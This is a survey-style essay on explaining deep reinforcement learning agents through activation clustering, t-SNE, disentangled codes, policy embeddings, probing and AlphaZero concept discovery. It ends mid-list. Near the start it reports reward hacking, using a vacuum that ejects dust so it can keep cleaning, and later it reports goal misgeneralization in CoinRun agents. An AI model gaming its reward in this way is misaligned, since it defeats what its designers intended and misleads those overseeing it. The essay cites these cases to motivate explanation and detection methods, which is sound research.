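# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents through learned representations and extracted logic rules

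## Deep reinforcement learning agents and what an explanation of one must do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent observes an environment, chooses actions in it, and learns from rewards by trial and error. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play Atari games, Go and StarCraft II and to control robots. The network stores what the agent has learned in its weights, which are often millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the agent took a particular action. The field of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) tries to explain why agents act as they do.

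Explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents are needed partly for practical reasons. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) names several uses, including checking before deployment that an agent does not rely on an accidental correlation, and catching reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. The paper's example of reward hacking is a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning.

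Two families of methods are used to explain deep reinforcement learning agents. One finds or builds a representation inside the agent that people can read. The other rewrites the agent's behaviour as rules, decision trees, state machines or logic programs.

### States, values and advantages

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

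In this example, an agent starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with a key in the left cell and a locked door in the right cell. It can move left or right. Entering the left cell picks up the key. Entering the right cell with the key opens the door, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A state consists of the agent's cell and whether it has the key, so the agent has a choice to make in four states: middle without the key, right without the key, left with the key, and middle with the key.

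A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The best policy here fetches the key and then walks to the door: left, right, right. The return is the total discounted reward of an episode,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

which comes to 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s under the policy. It is 8.1 at the start, 9 in the left cell with the key, and 10 in the middle with the key. The action value Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. An agent that starts by going right walks to a locked door and has to come back, which wastes two steps, so Q(start, right) = 0.9² × 8.1, or about 6.56.

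The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) compares the expected return from taking an action with the expected return from following the policy. At the start it is 0 for left and about −1.54 for right. When the agent is in the same cell with the key, left is the wrong move and has an advantage of 8.1 − 10 = −1.9. Advantages therefore measure how much return a mistake loses, and some methods that copy a policy use gaps of this kind to focus on the states where mistakes lose a lot of return.

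A policy also determines which states the agent visits. Under the best corridor policy, the agent passes through three of the four states once each and never reaches the fourth, where it is in front of the door without the key. The state distribution is therefore one third for each of those three and zero for the fourth. A claim that a copy agrees with the agent "95% of the time" means little unless it specifies the state distribution over which agreement was measured. Someone who only watches this agent will learn nothing about the fourth state.

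### How a network gets from an observation to an action

A neural policy takes in pixels, or a list of features such as positions and speeds, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next layer. For images, the first layers are usually convolutional, meaning they slide the same small filters across the whole picture. The network's latent representation is the vector of activations it computes before choosing an action.

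The last layer turns that vector into a choice of action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the two most common designs. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one estimated Q value per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest value. Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimization, adjust the action probabilities directly. The DQN that made the approach famous in 2015 reduced four frames of 84 by 84 pixels (28,224 numbers) to 512 activations before its output layer. It was trained to estimate Q values accurately, and nothing in that training required any one of the 512 activations to represent the ball or the paddle.

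Often the agent receives only an observation, a partial view of the state. Suppose the corridor agent sees which cell it is in but not whether it carries the key. In the middle cell it must go left on the first visit and right on the second, and no fixed mapping from the current observation to an action can do both. A recurrent policy solves this with a memory vector, the hidden state. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the new observation, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and uses the result to pick the action. The corridor task needs only one bit of memory, but a trained network may well spread that bit over dozens of continuous numbers, and explaining the policy then requires recovering it.

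Several methods in both families use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input x into a code z, a decoder turns z back into a reconstruction x̂, and training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. The input can be a game screen or the activations of another network. With unlimited room, the code could simply copy the input, so designers restrict it. They give it fewer numbers than the input (a bottleneck), allow only a few of its entries to be nonzero at once, or limit each entry to a few possible values. A small reconstruction error shows that the code has kept most of the information, but not that a person can name what an entry stands for or that the agent acts on it.

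### Why sequences of decisions resist explanation

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that methods for explaining image classifiers lose much when applied to agents, though applying them is easy because an agent also maps an input to an output. A classifier's inputs are independent of one another and its answer to one does not affect the next, whereas the states an agent sees depend on its earlier actions. An agent also has no fixed, labelled training set for an explanation method to use.

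Their illustration is a grid with keys and locks of several colours and some squares of ice, where each step carries a small chance of a large penalty. The agent moves right, and a user asks why. The reason could be a past event, such as picking up the blue key some steps ago, which is why the agent is now heading for the blue lock. It could be a future goal many steps away. Or it could be a preference for speed over safety, which leads the agent to take the faster route across the ice. The action is the same in each case, and a heat map of the current screen could be too.

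Delayed effects add to the difficulty. *State2Explanation* (2023) points out that in a long task, an action may have no direct bearing on the goal and matter only because it sets up a later state and action that do. The corridor is a small example of this, because the right first move takes the agent away from the only reward.

### Agreeing with an agent and explaining it

Post hoc methods explain an agent after training, without changing it. Built-in methods constrain the agent during training so that its policy is itself readable, for example as a short list of rules. Either kind of explanation can be local, explaining one decision, or global, describing the whole policy. Most post hoc methods for extracting rules train a readable model, called the student, to copy the neural policy, called the teacher.

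The obvious test of a student is fidelity, which is how often it chooses the teacher's action over a stated distribution of states. Faithfulness is a stronger property, requiring that an explanation describe the computation that produced the action. The literature often does not separate the two. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats them under one heading and, for explanations that can simulate a model's output, defines faithfulness as how well they approximate it. Cheng and colleagues also list both terms under a single metric. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that equating the two assumes that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

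That assumption fails even in the corridor. Suppose the trained network, the teacher, goes right when the agent carries the key and left otherwise. A first student that follows the rule "go left on the first step, then always go right" matches every action the teacher takes in ordinary play. But if both start in the right cell without the key, the teacher goes back for it and earns a return of 7.29, while the student takes one step left, returns to the locked door and never leaves.

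More data would have exposed that student's error, but not the error of a second student with the rule "go right if no key lies in the left cell, otherwise go left". In all four states the environment can produce, the key is missing from the left cell exactly when the agent carries it, so this student has 100% fidelity even though its stated reason is wrong. Only an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether behaviour follows the explanation, can distinguish this student from the teacher. If we remove the key while the agent stands empty-handed in the middle, the teacher goes left and the student goes right.

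Trained networks make this mistake too. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied networks that learn to copy an expert's actions, as a student learns from a teacher. They describe a network that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect for a cause. In experiments on Atari games, they printed a symbol for the expert's previous action on the screen and compared networks trained with and without it. All the networks reached near-zero error on expert data held out from training. In Pong, the network trained with the symbol had lower error but earned less reward when it played for itself, because the symbol then showed its own previous action instead of the expert's.

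A human observer can misread the agent in the same way. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "it wants the coin" and "it goes to the end" explained their behavior equally well. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about.

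Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes with post hoc models. A post hoc model that agreed with the original everywhere, and for the same reasons, would make the original unnecessary. One that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and even a near-perfect copy may use entirely different features. Rudin also denies that readable models must reduce accuracy, but the evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records, so it applies only weakly to an agent that learns from pixels.

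Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious about built-in explanations, which they think need the same tests as any other. They cite attention mechanisms, which weight the parts of an input and which many researchers took to be self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on them. The same caution applies to rule-based agents, because a rule can be legible while a neural network decides whether its conditions hold. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it futile to demand complete faithfulness, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and that it is better to ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs. That seems the right standard for agents. Low fidelity counts against an explanation directly, but an explanation with high fidelity can still be wrong. In work on language models, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that one model can predict another's outputs well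 without being driven by the same parts of the input.

### Where the two families stand in the field

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) has no agreed classification. Milani, Topin and colleagues (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) divide methods into those that explain single actions through the features behind them, those that explain the influence of training and the environment, and those that explain long-term behaviour. Qing, Liu and colleagues (*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) object that these classes overlap, since a policy written as a program belongs in two of them. They instead sort methods by whether they explain the agent model, the reward, the state or the task. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability"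 for an operation performed afterwards.

The two latest surveys disagree as well. Cheng and colleagues distinguish explanations at the level of features, states, training data and models. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, asks what a method explains (a policy, a sequence of steps or one action) and how. The same piece of work can land in quite different places:

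| Survey | Clusters of a network's activations | Decision-tree policies |
|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | Long-term behaviour | Feature importance |
| Cheng and colleagues | Feature level | Model level |
| Saulières | Policy, by visual analysis | Policy, by interpretable form |

Many other kinds of explanation fall outside these two families. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the screen that influenced an action, but they can mislead, as they have with agents that play Pong. Summaries show a user a few informative moments of play. Counterfactuals present a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently, and reward decomposition splits a Q value into parts that people can name, such as speed and safety. Other methods show what could happen next. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) samples a policy's actions in a simulator and presents the possible futures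 as a tree, which it demonstrates on traffic signals.

Saulières counts 176 works up to 2024 that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences. Of the 176, 88 present policies in readable form, most often as decision trees. In 54 of these the policy is readable by design, and in the other 34 it is copied from an opaque policy. Only three works visualise a network's latent space, all for DQNs playing Atari games. That figure somewhat understates the work on representations, because another 16 works that cluster states or transform them into readable ones appear under a separate heading. Cheng and colleagues list the close study of hidden representations among the field's future directions, as a tool for developers to find where a policy goes wrong.

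## Clustering an agent's internal states and comparing whole policies as vectors

A researcher who does not know which concepts an agent uses can still look for structure in its activations. If the network produces similar activations for states that a person would also group together, the groups may show how the agent divides up its task. Similarly, if a single vector can summarise a whole policy, distances between vectors may show which agents behave alike.

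### Clustering the activations of Atari agents

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, analysed DQNs that played the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, they recorded 120,000 states while the trained network played, keeping the last hidden layer's 512 activations and the network's value estimate for each state. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce the 512 activations to 50 dimensions, and t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) to reduce those to two or three.

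t-SNE first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For a state with activations xᵢ, the probability of picking state j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with the sum over all k other than i.

The method sets each width σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses through a parameter called perplexity. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the result to get one number Pᵢⱼ per pair. It computes a matching number Qᵢⱼ for each pair of points on the map, using 1/(1 + squared distance) in place of the exponential, and moves the points to reduce Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ). This sum grows quickly when neighbours in the original data land far apart on the map, but only slowly when distant points land close together.

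Zahavy and colleagues interpreted the map by colouring it with hand-extracted features, such as the ball's position, and looking at the screens behind individual points. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball gets above the wall. Three clusters held states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once in these clusters, the agent stayed until the tunnel was complete, then always left through the same small region of the map. Another cluster held states in which an emulator bug let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as evidence that the network groups states by how the game unfolds as well as by their pixels.

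In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. The clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. The value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and the agent never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. In Pacman, the clusters followed the fixed order in which the agent collected the four bonus bricks. Someone could learn the order of the bricks and the number of divers from a record of the games, but would have to look at the network to learn about the value estimates.

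### Building a smaller decision process over the clusters

Zahavy and colleagues also automated the grouping. Their semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP) has clusters as its states and "skills" as its actions, where a skill is a move from one cluster to another. They built it as follows:

1. Describe each game state by three numbers: its two t-SNE coordinates and its value estimate, all rescaled to the same variance.
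2. Group the states with a variant of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of K cluster centres. The variant compares each centre with a window of consecutive states, so that a momentary change does not put a state in a different cluster.
3. For each pair of clusters, average the number of steps and the discounted reward between entering the first and reaching the second.
4. Count how often the agent moves from each cluster to each other one, and drop moves with a probability below 0.1.
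5. Repeat this for 15 to 25 clusters and several window sizes, then pick a model that ranks well on four criteria, such as compact clusters and few moves between them.

In Breakout the result largely matched the clusters found by hand. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better, but this is a weak test because random clusters mix unrelated states. The values computed from the SAMDP were also close to the network's own estimates, but the value estimate was one of the three numbers used to form the clusters, which weakens this evidence.

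A better test used games that were not used to build the model. The experimenters estimated one set of transition probabilities from the highest-scoring training games and another from the lowest-scoring ones. They flagged a new game once its moves between clusters fitted the low-scoring set better. Unflagged games averaged a higher score than all test games together, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The gain comes from leaving out weak games rather than from better play, but the moves between clusters helped predict which games would go badly.

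### How t-SNE can mislead

Earlier theoretical work proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain well-separated ones. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that clusters in the map do not imply well-separated clusters in the data. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the map does not change.

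The silhouette score shows the effect. For each point, it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the point's own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 2, the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes them 101 and 104, so a is about 10.05, b is about 10.20 and the score falls to about 0.015. t-SNE draws the same picture in both cases, even though the clusters are barely separated in the second.

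Bergam and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which t-SNE hides real clusters. They drew 400 points from two well-separated groups in 2,000 dimensions, and after they added a single point at the overall mean, the map no longer showed the two clusters. t-SNE can also hide outliers. In a set of financial transactions, it mixed the fraudulent ones in with the rest, while PCA mostly kept them apart. A rare state in which an agent is about to fail could similarly be lost in an ordinary cluster.

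Reducing the data with PCA first, as Zahavy and colleagues did, prevents the exact cancellation, but Bergam and colleagues could still construct data sets with similar maps and very different separation. The SAMDP has the same problem because it clusters the t-SNE coordinates. A simple check is to compute silhouette scores on the original activations, using the cluster labels from the map, and to see whether the clusters reappear with a different random seed or sample of states.

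### Choosing and naming the clusters

Because Atari scenes are fixed, clusters of an agent's states may reflect only similar pixels. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) therefore uses Procgen games, which generate new levels with different scenery. It replaces t-SNE with a small network that learns to map activations to two dimensions, and assigns each state to the nearest of eight learned centres. Halving the number of states or changing the seed drastically changed the t-SNE maps but not the learned map.

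However, the added network trains together with the agent, and its loss pulls the agent's activations into denser clusters. A t-SNE map of an ordinary CoinRun agent showed no clear clusters, so at least some of the structure seems to come from the method. A comparison with untrained networks gave mixed results. Training reduced the probability that consecutive states fall in different clusters from 28% to 11% in FruitBot and from 58% to 22% in Jumper, but only from 27.1% to 26.8% in Ninja. After training, though, Ninja's clusters contained screens that differed more in their pixels.

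Researchers choose the number of clusters partly for convenience. Zhang and colleagues chose eight so that most clusters would have a single meaning, though a few had two. Zahavy and colleagues limited theirs to between 15 and 25 because smaller models were too simple to analyse and larger ones too cumbersome.

The researchers also chose the names. Fifteen people watched clips from Zhang and colleagues' clusters and mostly agreed that the clips matched the descriptions, with average ratings of 4.16 to 4.36 out of 5. But agreeing with a description is easier than supplying one, and people can do either and still be wrong about what the network responds to. One cluster in Jumper was described as "The agent is touching the carrot below". When the researchers erased the carrot from a screen in that cluster, the state stayed where it was. The cluster seems to depend on an on-screen radar that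 points towards the carrot. In Ninja, an agent paced back and forth on a ledge while its states stayed in the cluster named for reaching the mushroom. The right-hand wall was in view but the mushroom was not, which recalls the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

Cluster names need checks like erasing the carrot. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups segments of play in a grid world and describes the groups as exploring, crossing lava and approaching the goal. If "crossing lava" is the right name, similar movement over ordinary floor should fall into a different group.

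Even a stable, correctly named cluster may have no effect on the agent's choices. A DQN's output layer is linear, so each Q value is a weighted sum of the 512 activations plus a constant. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, which means the output layer responds to at most 18 directions in the 512-dimensional space. Two states can be far apart in the remaining directions and still have identical Q values. Clustering only the part of the activations that affects the output would remove such differences. Researchers can test a cluster's effect more directly by changing the activations and checking whether the action changes, as they also do with concepts found by a probe.

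### Disentangled representations

Clustering leaves the individual activations as hard to read as before. A disentangled representation is one in which each entry, or small group of entries, tracks one factor of the scene, such as an object's colour, and ignores the others. The β-VAE, a kind of autoencoder, tries to learn one without labels by maximising

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here x is the observation and z is its code. The encoder q(z|x) outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the code, and the first term measures how well the decoder p(x|z) reconstructs the observation from a sample of that code. The second term penalizes q(z|x) for departing from p(z), a fixed distribution in which all entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Any entry that carries information about the observation incurs some penalty, because only an entry that ignores the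 observation can always match p(z) exactly. With β = 1 this is the ordinary variational autoencoder. A larger β forces the network to encode less information and to encode it efficiently, which often leads it to represent separate factors in separate entries.

In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) applied disentangled representations to reinforcement learning. They trained a β-VAE on observations collected without any reward, froze the encoder and trained a policy on its codes, then tested the agent in changed surroundings with no further training. In one task, the agent had to collect cans and balloons and avoid hats and cakes. It saw cans and hats only in a green room while learning the policy, but the test put them in a pink one. An entangled code might store "can in a green room" as one feature, which would be useless in the pink room. Across tasks and learning algorithms, the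 disentangled agents improved on standard ones by a median factor of 2.7. Agents with more disentangled codes also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.6.

Researchers can see what an entry stands for by varying it, holding the others fixed and looking at the decoded images. In the robot-arm task, single entries controlled the position of the arm or of the object. This makes the policy's input more readable, but the policy itself is still a neural network. The code can also omit parts of the scene. In the room task, the objects vanished from the reconstructions at the values of β needed to separate the factors, because they covered few pixels. Higgins and colleagues had to measure reconstruction error on the features of a second autoencoder to get the objects back.

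Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled observations alone. Suppose a ball's horizontal and vertical positions, z₁ and z₂, are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Then u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and a decoder that converts them back to z₁ and z₂ produces exactly the same images. The true pair therefore can't be identified from the images, even though changing u moves the ball diagonally and so changes both positions. The theorem states that whenever two or more independent factors have a joint density, infinitely many such remappings exist in which every new variable depends on every old one.

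*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may still have structure that favours the right solution, but in practice that structure did not reliably lead to it. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no way to identify good models without labels.

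The situation is somewhat better for agents, because a simulator can often supply the true factors as labels. An agent's data also come as sequences that its own actions influence, and Locatello and colleagues name such data as a promising source of the missing information. Higgins and colleagues had in effect supplied their own assumption, that objects and rooms vary independently, by showing the β-VAE every object in every room.

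### Describing a whole policy with one vector

The methods so far describe single states. To compare agents, researchers can use an encoder to turn each policy, or a record of its play, into one vector, called a policy embedding. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* by encoding each pair of observation and action in an episode and averaging the results. They trained the encoder on two tasks at once. In the imitation task, a second network predicted an agent's actions in one episode from the vector of another episode by the same agent. In the identification task, the encoder had to place the vectors of two episodes by the same agent closer together than those of episodes by different agents.

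Grover and colleagues tested this on 25 simulated wrestling robots. The average distance between vectors from the same agent's episodes was 0.22 times the distance between vectors from different agents' episodes, and 0.21 times for agents the encoder had never seen. A ratio of 1 would mean that the vectors carried no information about identity. In a cooperative communication game, the ratio was 0.54 for familiar agents and 0.85 for new ones, so the vectors barely distinguished the new agents. They also trained a wrestler that took its opponent's vector as input. It did worse when they gave it a different opponent's vector, which shows that it was using the vector.

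Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, compared several encoders on two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, which have 12 and 936 distinct decision situations. Their trajectory encoder uses contrastive learning. It takes two episodes by the same policy against different opponents, with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, and minimises

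−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t)],

where sim is the cosine similarity, t is a constant and the sum runs over all other episodes in the batch. Training therefore pulls the two episodes together and pushes episodes by other policies away.

The researchers then fitted a linear model that uses each policy's vector to predict its average winnings against a random opponent. The table gives the model's reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the mean. It also gives the share of episodes that a linear classifier matched to the correct agent out of 500, where guessing would give 0.2%.

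| Representation | Error reduction, Kuhn | Error reduction, Leduc | Agents identified, Leduc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed network weights | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Full table of action probabilities | 71.9% | 22.0% | not tested |
| Trajectory encoder | 71.1% | 27.8% | 57.8% |
| Encoder of Grover and colleagues | 72.4% | 32.3% | 38.9% |

The failure of the weights is unsurprising, because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing the policy. Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of how differently two agents behave. Of the other two encoders, the one trained to imitate the agent predicts winnings better, while the one trained only to tell agents apart identifies them better. The distance between two agents can therefore only be interpreted relative to the task the encoder was trained on.

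Wang and colleagues also present a t-SNE map of 1,000 Kuhn poker players in which the trajectory encoder separates aggressive players from passive ones. The prediction results are stronger evidence, given the problems with t-SNE, but they come from randomly initialised networks, and trained agents may differ in subtler ways.

In other recent encoders, the distance between policy vectors has other meanings. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) averages the vectors of several episodes per policy to compare how policies behave separately from how they score. *Lever* (2026) represents a policy by the expected totals of chosen state features, accumulated from a fixed set of starting states, and uses these totals to predict the policy's return. The predictions depend on how well stored data cover the relevant behaviour. In *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026),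 a decoder recovers both the policy and its value function from the vector, which lets users search the vectors for a policy that meets given criteria.

An encoder that works from episodes can compare only behaviour that occurs in them. It would give the same vector to the corridor teacher and to the student that checks the left cell for the key, because they behave differently only after someone removes the key.

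## Testing whether an agent represents a concept and acts on it

Clustering finds groups in an agent's activations, and people then name the groups. In probing, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as whether a chess player is in check, and then tests whether the agent's activations represent it. If they do, the researcher can change the activations and see whether the agent acts differently.

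### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. Researchers build a linear one as follows:

1. Collect many states and label each with the concept's value, by hand or with a program.
2. Run the trained network on every state, without changing its weights, and record the activations z at one layer.
3. Fit a linear model, w·z + b, that predicts the label. For a yes-or-no concept, the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability.
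4. Measure how well the model predicts the labels of states held out from the fitting.

Researchers keep probes simple because a large probe could learn to compute the concept itself. In chess, a deep network can learn to detect check from the positions of the pieces alone, so its success would not show that the agent represents check.

Even a linear probe should be compared with three other probes. The first is fitted to the raw observation. The second is fitted to the same network with random weights, because untrained layers also mix the input into thousands of new features, some of which may happen to help. The third is fitted to shuffled labels, which shows what score a probe can get when the labels are unrelated to the input. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes a language model for the kind of intervention a situation calls for. Shuffled labels still gave a score of about 0.29, so a score of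 0.3 would have been almost no evidence that the model represents this concept.

Researchers can also vary the size of the probe to test whether it computes the answer itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes an agent's upcoming moves from its activations. If the probes were computing the route themselves, larger ones should do better, but a two-layer probe beat a four-layer one. The two-layer probe predicted the next move with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

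A network cannot add information about the state that its input lacks, so a higher score at a deeper layer means that the network has put the information into a form that a linear model can use. Suppose a concept is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, equals 1 and the other equals 0. No weighted sum of a and b separates the true cases from the false ones. But if a layer also computes the product ab, a linear probe can compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when the concept is true and 0 when it is false.

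### Information an agent has but does not use

Suppose the corridor agent's network has two activations. The first, h₁, is 1 if the agent carries the key and 0 if it does not. The second, h₂, is −1, 0 or 1 for the left, middle or right cell. The agent goes right if 2h₁ − 1 is positive and left otherwise. A probe on h₂ can predict with perfect accuracy whether the agent is in the right cell, but the agent's choice does not depend on h₂.

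Real networks may carry such information because their layers pass parts of the input along, or because they use it to compute another output, such as a value estimate. Information about the future is especially easy to misread. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that a language model's activations may predict a later event only because the same information helps with the current prediction.

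Changing an agent's activations can show whether it uses them. Adding 1 to h₂ never changes the corridor agent's action, whereas adding 1 to h₁ sends an empty-handed agent towards the locked door. The agent therefore uses h₁, but it is still unclear what h₁ represents. In ordinary play, the agent is carrying the key exactly when the key is absent from the left cell, so probes for both concepts would find h₁. Only a change to the environment, such as removing the key, could distinguish the two concepts.

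### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. During play, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores possible continuations, uses the network to evaluate them and picks a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) probed the network without the search.

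They sampled positions from 100,000 games in a database of human chess, using up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe and 30,000 to test it. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates positions with hand-written scores for such things as king safety and mobility. They programmed another 116 concepts themselves. Each of the 20 blocks in AlphaZero's network outputs 16,384 activations, or 256 per square, so they added a penalty that drives most of a probe's weights to zero. For a numerical concept, the probe minimises

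(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where cₙ is the concept's value in position n and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They scored these probes with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the mean.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every block and for many checkpoints saved during training. Their results therefore include two of the comparisons described above, with the raw input (block 0) and with the untrained network (step 0). Probes fitted to random labels scored zero throughout.

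Many concepts were hard to decode for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then their scores rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the early blocks and levelled off by the tenth. In a longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score from 64,000 steps onwards. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, scored poorly throughout.

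A probe may score low even when the network represents the concept. For example, one channel might mark an opposing queen that can be captured, on whichever square it stands. A probe that can keep only a few weights will cover the squares where this happens most often and miss the others.

In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and material imbalance peaked in early blocks and then fell, which suggests that the networks use these concepts in intermediate steps. An analysis of only the last hidden layer, like Zahavy and colleagues' analysis of Atari agents, could miss them.

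The probes also gave evidence that the network looks ahead without search. With each successive block, it became easier to decode whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. In the 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score rated White's position furthest above Stockfish's own score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges of pieces, so its evaluation formula does not need to account for how they end. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if the network's evaluation accounts for the rest.

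McGrath and colleagues examined how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position by fitting a model, tanh(w·c + b), that predicts the network's value estimate from the concept scores c. When the only inputs were differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the piece values that chess players use. With Stockfish's concepts as inputs, material was already a significant predictor after 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility gained much weight only from 32,000 steps. Imbalance ended up with a weight near zero, although the probes could decode it from early blocks, so the network seems to compute it without using it directly in its evaluation. But the model only measures correlation, and a concept can predict the value estimate without influencing it.

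McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the concepts, and the longer version of their paper explains why this is hard in chess. If a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so changing one concept changes another. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may put the network in a state that never occurs in play, where its output means little.

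### Extracting new chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

These probes can find only concepts that people already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searches the same system for new ones. It represents a concept as a vector in a layer's activation space and looks for concepts that could explain why AlphaZero chooses one plan over another.

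The search tree contains the line of play that AlphaZero chose and lines that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations after t moves of a chosen and a rejected line. Schut and colleagues solve

minimise Σᵢ |vᵢ| such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

The resulting vector v has few nonzero entries, and the chosen line scores at least as high on it as the rejected line at every step. As written, the constraints also allow v = 0, so a solver has to exclude it. The method adds further constraints from rejected lines that branch off later, and reverses the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

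Many of these vectors fit only one position or repeat a known idea, so the researchers filtered them in three ways:

- **Late learning.** They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.
- **Teachability.** For each concept, they collected other positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfied the same constraints. They took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It had to learn more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
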